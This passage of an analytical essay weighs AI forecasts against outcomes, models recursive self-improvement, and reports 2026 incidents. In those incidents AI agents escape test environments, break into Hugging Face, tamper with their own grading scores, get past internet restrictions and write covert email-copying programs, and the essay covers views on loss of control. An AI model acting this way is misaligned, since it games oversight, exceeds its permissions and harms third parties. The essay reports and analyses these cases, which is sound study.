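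The team say most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule too. They predicted that AI agents would appear in mid-2025, impress people in demonstrations, prove unreliable and struggle to attract many users, while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. That describes 2025 well. They were wrong about competition, putting the leading company three to nine months ahead in the scenario, when they now think the real lead was two months at most. Other predictions were unlikely to be wrong. For example, the scenario describes how companies train AI to follow a written specification of its behaviour, which the team admit was already true when they published.

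In all these cases, the forecasters graded their own work. They published their calculations and reported embarrassing results, but they also decided which statements counted as predictions and what "on pace" meant. Newman's assessment is the closest to an independent grade, but he started from the team's numbers.

One of Newman's readers raised a more basic objection, that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, AI keeps improving much as it has been, and in the second, from early 2027, it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate forecasts about the first don't show that the second will happen. The *AI 2027* team partly agree, since they expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to tell whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

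### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, made a famous failed forecast about AI and jobs. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The ten years are now almost over. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 35% over the same decade, so their real pay went up by roughly a tenth.

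Hinton was partly right about capability. Within a few years, researchers had built systems that matched radiologists in tests of specific tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray. But a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong, including rare conditions for which developers have few example scans. Mousa also found that many systems did worse in hospitals than in tests. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let AI read scans alone.

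Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI had done all the reading instantly and radiologists had spent the time saved on their other work, they could have handled at most 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6 times, as many cases. Meanwhile, doctors kept ordering more scans. A hospital that can read scans faster may decide to take more, which uses up some of the time saved.

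Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, which may turn out to be true. But he had also given career advice, which depended on what hospitals would do. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so if students had followed his advice, hospitals would now be short of thousands of radiologists.

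The radiology case is a strong argument against predicting employment from capability alone, but a weaker one against scenarios. Hinton made a remark and never worked through what a hospital would do in 2019 and 2021 once the software arrived. Anyone writing that scenario would have had to decide who signs the report and who answers the surgeon's questions. Critics of AI forecasts also choose radiology because it supports their view, though Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that copywriters and translators have lost a substantial number of jobs.

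### Can AI outpredict trained forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor made their clearest checkable predictions in the same essay. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, "particularly teams of humans", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans have simple automated tools. They argue that such events are largely random. If good human forecasters are already about as accurate as possible, a more capable AI can't do much better.

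Some researchers claimed early on that AI had caught up with human forecasters. One team reported that its AI had an average Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a crowd of people (lower is better). But the team had applied a statistical correction only to the AI's probabilities. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 such analyses, also warns against trusting tests on past questions, because information about the answers can leak into the AI's research.

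Live tournaments avoid that problem, and AI has improved quickly in them. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its community of users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it.

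This doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People entered the Cup as individuals and weren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The questions also went well beyond geopolitics, to the price of oil and the spread of a virus. The best of several hundred entrants is bound to have had some luck too.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a closer match. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters worked as a team on 99 questions against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus had selected the bots on different questions and hid the professionals' answers from them. For a question that resolves "yes", it calculates the score like this:

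score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The bots averaged −1.25, roughly what they would get by giving the true outcome a 49.4% probability whenever the professionals gave it 50%. The difference was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20, equivalent to 41% against 50%. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

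The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable, and calls AI's tournament victories "exhibition results". Its author works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he would have gained by presenting the victories as more important.

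AI has now matched people, which Narayanan and Kapoor never ruled out. Their theory implies that AI should more or less stop improving at this task, because people are already near the limit. If the bots' average goes from −20 to −1 and then to +20, the theory is wrong. If it stays near zero for several years while AI gets much better at other things, they will have made an impressive prediction that few others would have.

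The Cup's questions covered about four months, and nobody has rigorously tested AI on forecasts several years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander, who writes the blog, says experts think AI still trails the top human forecasters on these questions.

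### Can it outpersuade people?

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

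This falls short of a refutation because donating to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interest. The essay made the same point a year earlier about a different experiment, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. It argued that people often donate voluntarily, so such tests don't show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

Their prediction therefore holds as worded, but their reasoning looks weaker, because they had listed persuasion as an area where people already perform close to the limit. If AI can raise three times as much money as professionals, then professionals were nowhere near the limit for that task, and it's not obvious why they would be near it for harmful ones. A direct test would have to measure something like how many people an AI can persuade to send their savings to a stranger. No ethics committee would allow that, so the first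 good evidence may come from fraud statistics.

The result also suggests that Kokotajlo's mistake about propaganda was in predicting what people would do with AI's ability to persuade. By 2026 AI could persuade people very effectively under test conditions, much as he had expected, but the political consequences he described still hadn't appeared.

### The joint statement a year later

When the two teams published their joint essay in November 2025, they agreed on several predictions. Three of them already face some evidence.

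The teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on all the benchmarks that developers cited for their leading models in 2025. They extended this to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% with software that OpenAI had designed to help it manage its memory. On this evidence, AI is well ahead of the predicted schedule. But the teams only said this was "possible", so they could hardly have been wrong. Flaws in some benchmarks may also make it impossible to tell whether the prediction came true. OpenAI audited 138 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions.

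They also wrote in Asterisk that until strong AGI exists, AI will mostly be a tool and "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". METR estimated in 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent three days attacking the website Hugging Face without being told to. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. Whether the prediction has failed depends on what counts as "long", which the teams didn't define.

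The third prediction is the most doubtful. Both teams expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that the others could contain errors. If mathematics counts as science and the important proofs are correct, this probably was independent discovery, and both teams were too cautious by more than two years. In September, Anthropic had said that its AI helped to discover a new enzyme system, but that wasn't an independent discovery. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with the AI.

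That would help correct the idea that one side always expects too much of AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues signed the same sentence as Narayanan and Kapoor, who had more reason to be surprised.

Nobody can score the teams' claim about booking flights yet, because it concerns the end of 2029.

### Expert panels and surveys

Panels of forecasters are a useful check on both camps because they give probabilities that other people can score. In 2022, FRI asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the forecasts' Brier scores were about 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst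 possible score of 1.

FRI now runs a larger expert panel. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, it said recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters generally do well by assuming that things will change slowly, but that assumption seems to have made their forecasts less accurate here.

But forecasters who follow AI closely have recently made the opposite mistake. In a survey at the end of 2024, respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified a year later would be 88%, and it was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, expected slightly too much progress on benchmarks and far too little revenue. She noted that this was the reverse of what people usually assume about forecasters like her. Bolder forecasters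 were further off. *2025 in AI predictions* records one who expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2%.

The two results are compatible. FRI's forecasters made their predictions in 2022, before ChatGPT, about events up to three years away. The people in the later survey already knew how fast benchmark scores had been rising and were predicting only a year ahead. They may have extended a steep trend a little too far.

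Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* warns against reading much into the overshoot. It also points out that someone can expect AGI late because she thinks benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because she thinks they are poor indicators of AGI. In the second case, a correct forecast of next year's scores is no evidence for or against her AGI date, which weakens every benchmark comparison in this debate.

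Long-range models of AI progress can also get one component wrong and the others right. Kokotajlo had used projections by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for parts of his 2021 essay. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of her work and of a later model by Tom Davidson. According to the review, Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But they expected better algorithms to add 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could achieve, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies the result by 3.7, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243.

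### Current median dates

The main forecasts of advanced AI now stand as follows:

| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
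| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The rows describe different events, so the 23 years between the first and last overstate the disagreement. FRI's definition is especially demanding because it requires AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. FRI's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The experts' median probability of that is 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

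If the experts have been underestimating benchmark scores, their date for AGI may also be too late, though they may still be right that occupations are harder to master than tests. The scenario team has moved its dates later and then earlier again since publication, so anyone who planned around a single edition would have relied on dates that were about to change.

### How much this record can support

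Forecasters have done best on capability. Kokotajlo foresaw the main steps from chatbots to agents, and *AI 2027* described the AI of 2025 well but dated it slightly too early. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated capability, and the most cautious panels made the largest errors.

Forecasts of deployment have been wrong in both directions. Nearly everyone underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, including people who expected its abilities to grow quickly. Hinton greatly overestimated how quickly it would replace radiologists. Forecasters who treat "adoption" as a single quantity will get at least one of these wrong, because spending on AI can grow several times over while the number of radiologists also rises.

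The social predictions have been the least accurate, although there are very few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that social effects are harder to predict than capability, and the results of Kokotajlo's essay support this. But this is weak evidence that deployment-based forecasting is more accurate, because Narayanan and Kapoor avoided the same mistakes mainly by making no detailed predictions about society.

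All of this evidence comes from a few sources: Kokotajlo's essay, one scenario that its own authors graded, one remark about radiologists, two predictions that nobody has tested as worded, one joint statement and a few surveys. Many of the essay's 35 graded claims depend on the same assumption, that larger language models would keep getting more useful. Once that turned out to be true, many of those claims were likely to come true together, so they amount to fewer than 35 independent tests.

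The record is even weaker evidence of which camp is right. Both expected that, until 2027, AI would improve quickly while the economy stayed much the same, so the fact that this has happened is little evidence for either. They disagree about whether automated research will lead to superintelligence within a year or two or AI will take decades to transform the economy, and it's too early to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years could be proved wrong early, but nobody can confirm it before 2075.

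Forecasters could make their accuracy easier to check over the next few years by copying the format of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, including mathematics, video games and everyday logistics, the paper names one task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. If these probabilities are sound, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Managing all ten would suggest that the probabilities were too low, and managing none would suggest that they were far too high.

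The same format would work for forecasts of deployment. For example, a forecaster could give an 80% chance that more than 29% of American businesses will tell the Census Bureau in October 2027 that they use AI, and a 20% chance that more than 38% will.

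## Can AI have large effects before it is in ordinary use?

The most serious objection to deployment-based forecasting is that it misses what AI companies are doing with models they haven't released. The Census Bureau's figures, for example, cover only how many American businesses use AI. In *AI 2027*, an AI company's own models take over its research while most offices still work much as before, and the economy changes the following year. A survey would show that change only after the decisive events had happened.

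An unreleased model could also do direct harm, and this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test. Runaway self-improvement, by contrast, is still only a prediction.

### A simple model of self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply that an explosion may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

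A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose AI does all the research at an AI company, and its capability is measured by how much research it does in a month. Let *r* be the number of times its capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

If *r* is 1.2, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for capability to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is now twice as fast, so it finishes in 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 of the time. In general:

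time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 0.8, the ratio is 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace never changes. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
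| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

In every row the AI ends up about 1,000 times as capable as it started. With *r* at 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 55 months. Nothing can become infinitely capable, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow the growth before then. Even a forecaster who is sure that *r* is below 1 can't rule out very large effects, because a thousandfold improvement in 12 years is still fast.

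### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 50 experiments a week, and its researchers have 100 ideas. If AI comes up with 10,000 ideas, the company can still test only 50 of them. It may choose a better 50 or find ways to test each one with fewer chips, but nobody knows how much that would help. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

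Better methods may also need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the company's methods and *T* is its computing power for training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If AI then makes the methods ten times as good but the company gets no more chips, capability is still 10,000. Real methods probably don't depend on scale that heavily. But research cited in the paper found that methods for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year on the largest computers and only 1.5-fold on small ones.

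The model also treats *r* as constant. Suppose training has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Even if it made that stage free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

However, leaving out computing power also overlooks a way the loop can get stronger. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. A company that kept its best models secret would give up some of that revenue, though AI companies still get most of their money from investors. So the loop depends partly on ordinary customers, or on investors who expect to see those customers later. It also depends on the public, since local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

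Finally, the model assumes that AI needs no help from people. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts this in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He says a researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents at once, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI models to have the same problem when they manage other agents. Agents based on the same model also tend to come up with similar ideas, so adding more of them helps less and less.

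Lambert also thinks AI is much better at improving one score at a time than at balancing many goals, which is what the best researchers do. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate about "AutoML", software that was supposed to design AI models automatically but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, and he thinks they could soon replace many remote workers. But he predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line than an explosion. His argument is convincing about the agents of 2026, though it relies mostly on his experience of the field, and he doesn't estimate how much each obstacle slows progress.

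### How much AI research does AI do?

Nearly all the evidence on this comes from AI companies. One exception is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

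| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported by Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Pace of AI progress | No sustained doubling | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Staff's estimate of their gain from AI | About fourfold | Self-reported by Anthropic's staff |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold growth from 2024 to mid-2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
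| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of research computing spent on running coding models | Hundredfold growth in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI |
| Two unpublished research questions | Engineering done, both results rejected | Kirgis and colleagues |

Anthropic's first two figures are consistent. Claude can "lead" work that people still supervise, so 26% is not the share that Anthropic has fully automated. Even if Claude did that share of the work instantly, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of at most 1.35 times, well short of a doubling, assuming that Anthropic measures the share by how long the work used to take.

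METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now about twice its historical rate is harder to reconcile with the company's own finding. Perhaps the increase is too recent to count as sustained. Or the two organisations may have measured different things, which outsiders can't check because of the redactions.

OpenAI's hundredfold growth sounds enormous partly because it started from a small share. That share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% six months earlier. Still, companies don't usually use scarce chips on a tool that doesn't help them.

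In recent reports by Anthropic and OpenAI on their own models, the models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at difficult debugging. These results and the two case studies suggest that AI is already good at engineering and much weaker at judging which results are worth having. But the case studies covered only two questions, and the people who judged the answers had worked on the same questions, which made them well informed but hardly neutral.

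Sarma and colleagues say the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They think AI companies are best placed to track this but may be reluctant to share the results with competitors or regulators. A deployment-based forecaster could in principle study an AI company as she would any other adopter, by asking how many hours its staff use AI and what they produce, but the company would have to give her access.

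### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues have made the most careful public attempt to answer whether AI progress could keep accelerating if an AI company added no more people or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale.

They first estimate *r* at about 1, because AI methods became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. Based on Epoch's data, doubling that efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. When *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much new research, so the pace stays constant only if those 4.5 points roughly double the company's research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

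The only available estimate of the real gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later put their gain at fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points means multiplying by about 1.09 for each point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the methods would raise research effort by only about half, and the next doubling would take about 1.4 times as long unless the company hired more people or bought more chips.

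On this calculation, AI is helping to improve AI, but not enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on staff's estimates of their own productivity. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be about 4%. The estimates also cover only how much AI sped up the staff's own work, and human work is only part of what goes into research.

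But 9% is an average over 16 points. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the average over those eight would be 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper cites another estimate that AI methods as a whole have become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a figure of 9% would be enough. If the methods improved only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise to about 18%. A forecaster can therefore use published numbers to argue for or against an explosion. The calculation is more useful for showing what AI companies would have to disclose, such as how much computing they spend on running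 AI researchers, than as evidence against an explosion.

An acceleration might also be confined to a few subjects. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in programming, games and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, AI could solve famous mathematical problems while an insurer's claims department hardly changed. A deployment-based forecast for the insurer could then be accurate even during what many people would call an intelligence explosion. But an AI that was only good at improving AI might discover how to learn from a few examples, which would broaden the acceleration.

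Forecasters share this uncertainty. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, because an AI could build its successor unaided but no faster than people would.

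### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that outside limits would remain no matter how well an AI redesigned itself, so their argument doesn't depend on *r*. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they write that many of these limits "are (and should be)" outside the system. "Should be" makes this partly a recommendation, since people could choose to remove some of the limits.

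In their joint Asterisk essay with Kokotajlo's team, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to hold back AI self-improvement. But they have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. AI companies are trying to, and the public would probably hear late if one succeeded. Both teams agree in the essay that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. A company or government could gain capabilities far beyond anyone else's without selling AI to any workplace.

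The argument about data depends on how much AI needs. A reader of the joint essay asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor really thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If AI needs 10,000 examples, each improvement has to wait for a product to spread, but one travel agent could supply 10 in an afternoon.

Kokotajlo's side can also reply that capable AI would remove obstacles to its own adoption. A firm wouldn't need to redesign its procedures around strong AGI, just as it doesn't need to for a talented new employee.

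Suppose an insurer needs 12 months to adopt AI for handling claims. It spends four months connecting the AI to its old computers, three writing down procedures that only its staff know, and five getting approval from its regulator and negotiating with its staff. If a very capable AI did the first seven months' work in two weeks, the insurer would finish in five and a half months, less than half the time. The insurer could go much faster only if the AI also affected what regulators and employees decide.

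AI might help win approval by preparing a better application or making a more persuasive case. A new insurer built around AI would have no existing staff to negotiate with, though it would still need a licence. A government that feared losing a race with China might waive the approval altogether, as *AI 2027* imagines. The argument that AI could help remove obstacles to its own adoption is therefore strong where the obstacle is work that has to be done, and weaker where it is permission. The closest real example is the software company that gave much of its code review to AI within a year, but its managers were eager and it didn't need anyone's approval.

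### The attack on Hugging Face

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it. Several incidents in 2026 tested this claim.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and was supposed to be keeping them off the internet, but hundreds of agents got online anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, where the company did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

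The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to learn how OpenAI was grading them. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some of their assigned tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for other ways to pass. They divided up the work, shared what they found and tried to interfere with their own scores.

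There seems to be no public estimate of the attack's financial cost. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents had taken over "a large part of OpenAI", but OpenAI mentions only parts of its research systems. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the harm from this and similar incidents as relatively small.

Other companies then checked their own tests. Anthropic said on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations since April, and that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. *Are we losing control of AI?* in The Straits Times reports that Meta found breaches too. On 20 September an OpenAI agent still in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the training run.

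OpenAI has since started disclosing such cases regularly. It described six in September. In November it reported that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist manipulation.

### Poor security or early harm?

Many security specialists think the companies simply failed to take basic precautions, and plenty of evidence supports this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. The behaviour first appeared in May.

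Some commentators also object to how people describe these incidents. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that phrases such as "rogue agency" encourage people to see software as a mind. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But its writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion regardless of whether the agents were autonomous.

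People who worry about losing control of AI take the incident much more seriously. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), by one of the outside investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it as a major reason to slow down. He warned that if capabilities kept growing without enough safeguards, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His forecast is about much more capable agents, and the July attack is only weak evidence for it.

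OpenAI concluded that its models' behaviour was as much to blame as its security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. That seems right, because better security would have kept the agents inside, but they wouldn't have tried to get out if their training had made them respect the rules of the test.

The two sides differ most about what will happen as agents improve. In September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the specialists that the Hugging Face attack was mainly a security failure and that known methods would have prevented it. They are cautiously optimistic that such methods can keep up with more capable agents if companies invest enough in them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect every safeguard except good training to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The attack can't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI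 wasn't using the best security available.

For forecasting, when the harm occurred matters more than who was at fault. Even if the episode was entirely due to ordinary negligence, it happened before release, and nobody could have predicted it from figures on how many businesses use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, writing that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They also contrast development and testing with "widespread deployment", which suggests that they don't count testing as deployment. If so, their claim that risks arise only at deployment was false as originally stated.

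They say the incidents do support another of their claims, that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious damage. They point out that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and that the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. This is partly true, but the behaviour went on for about two months before the attack, and OpenAI noticed the July activity six days after the break-in ended. The sample is also biased because it includes only incidents that somebody detected, so an agent that hid its traces well wouldn't appear in it.

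### Why AI can be dangerous before it is useful

A *Financial Times* column, summarised in Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?*, suggests a general reason why harm could come before AI is in ordinary use. An AI that breaks into computers in half its attempts is already dangerous, but an employer who wants to replace a worker needs one that is almost perfectly reliable.

If an AI has an independent 50% chance of breaking into each target, an attacker who uses it on ten targets has a 99.9% chance of getting into at least one. But handling an insurance claim might take ten steps, all of which the AI has to get right. At 50% a step, it would complete about one claim in 1,000, and even at 95% it would complete only about 60% of them. The same AI could therefore be a serious threat to an insurer several years before it was much use for handling claims.

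In practice, failed attacks may alert the target, and attempts on similar systems tend to succeed or fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most cybercriminals find breaking in easier than making money from it, which is another limit outside the AI system. But they agree that cyberattacks are an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out with little help.

The same reasoning applies wherever failures have little consequence and one success does a lot of damage. It doesn't apply to most office work, where somebody has to find and correct every mistake. An unreleased model could shut down an insurer's computers, but it can't change how the insurer handles claims until the insurer starts using it.

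## Which basis leads to better decisions?

People need different forecasts for different decisions. Statistics on how many insurers use AI are of little use to an insurer that wants to protect its computers from AI attacks, but much more useful to one deciding how many claims handlers to train. The most accurate forecast isn't always the best guide. People also have to consider what is at stake, how long it takes to prepare and whether they could undo a mistake.

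### When the worse forecast leads to the better choice

As an invented example, suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a precaution against an AI-assisted attack that would do $50 billion of damage. The precaution would prevent a fifth of the damage, so it saves $10 billion if the attack happens and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of the attack, the precaution is worth taking when:

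10*p* > 1, or *p* > 10%

So it can make sense to pay for protection against something that probably won't happen.

Now suppose the true probability is 12%, and the government can consult two forecasters. One says 9% and the other says 30%. The first is much more accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.107 against 0.138. But 9% is below the threshold, so a government that trusts her skips a precaution it should take, while the exaggerated forecast leads to the right choice. (The mistake is cheap here, at $0.2 billion on average, because 12% is so close to the threshold.)

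The answer changes if the precaution itself does harm. Suppose it also costs society $4 billion whenever no attack was coming, because it keeps useful products off the market. Then it is worth taking when:

10*p* > 1 + 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 36%

Both forecasters would now correctly advise against the precaution. If it made attacks more damaging overall, it wouldn't be worth taking at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic restrictions on AI could do harm in both ways.

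### The case against drastic restrictions

They argue mainly against nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. A government might do this by licensing developers or by banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that this would leave many products relying on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Nonproliferation would also mean that only the companies that still had powerful models could do the safety research that requires full access to them.

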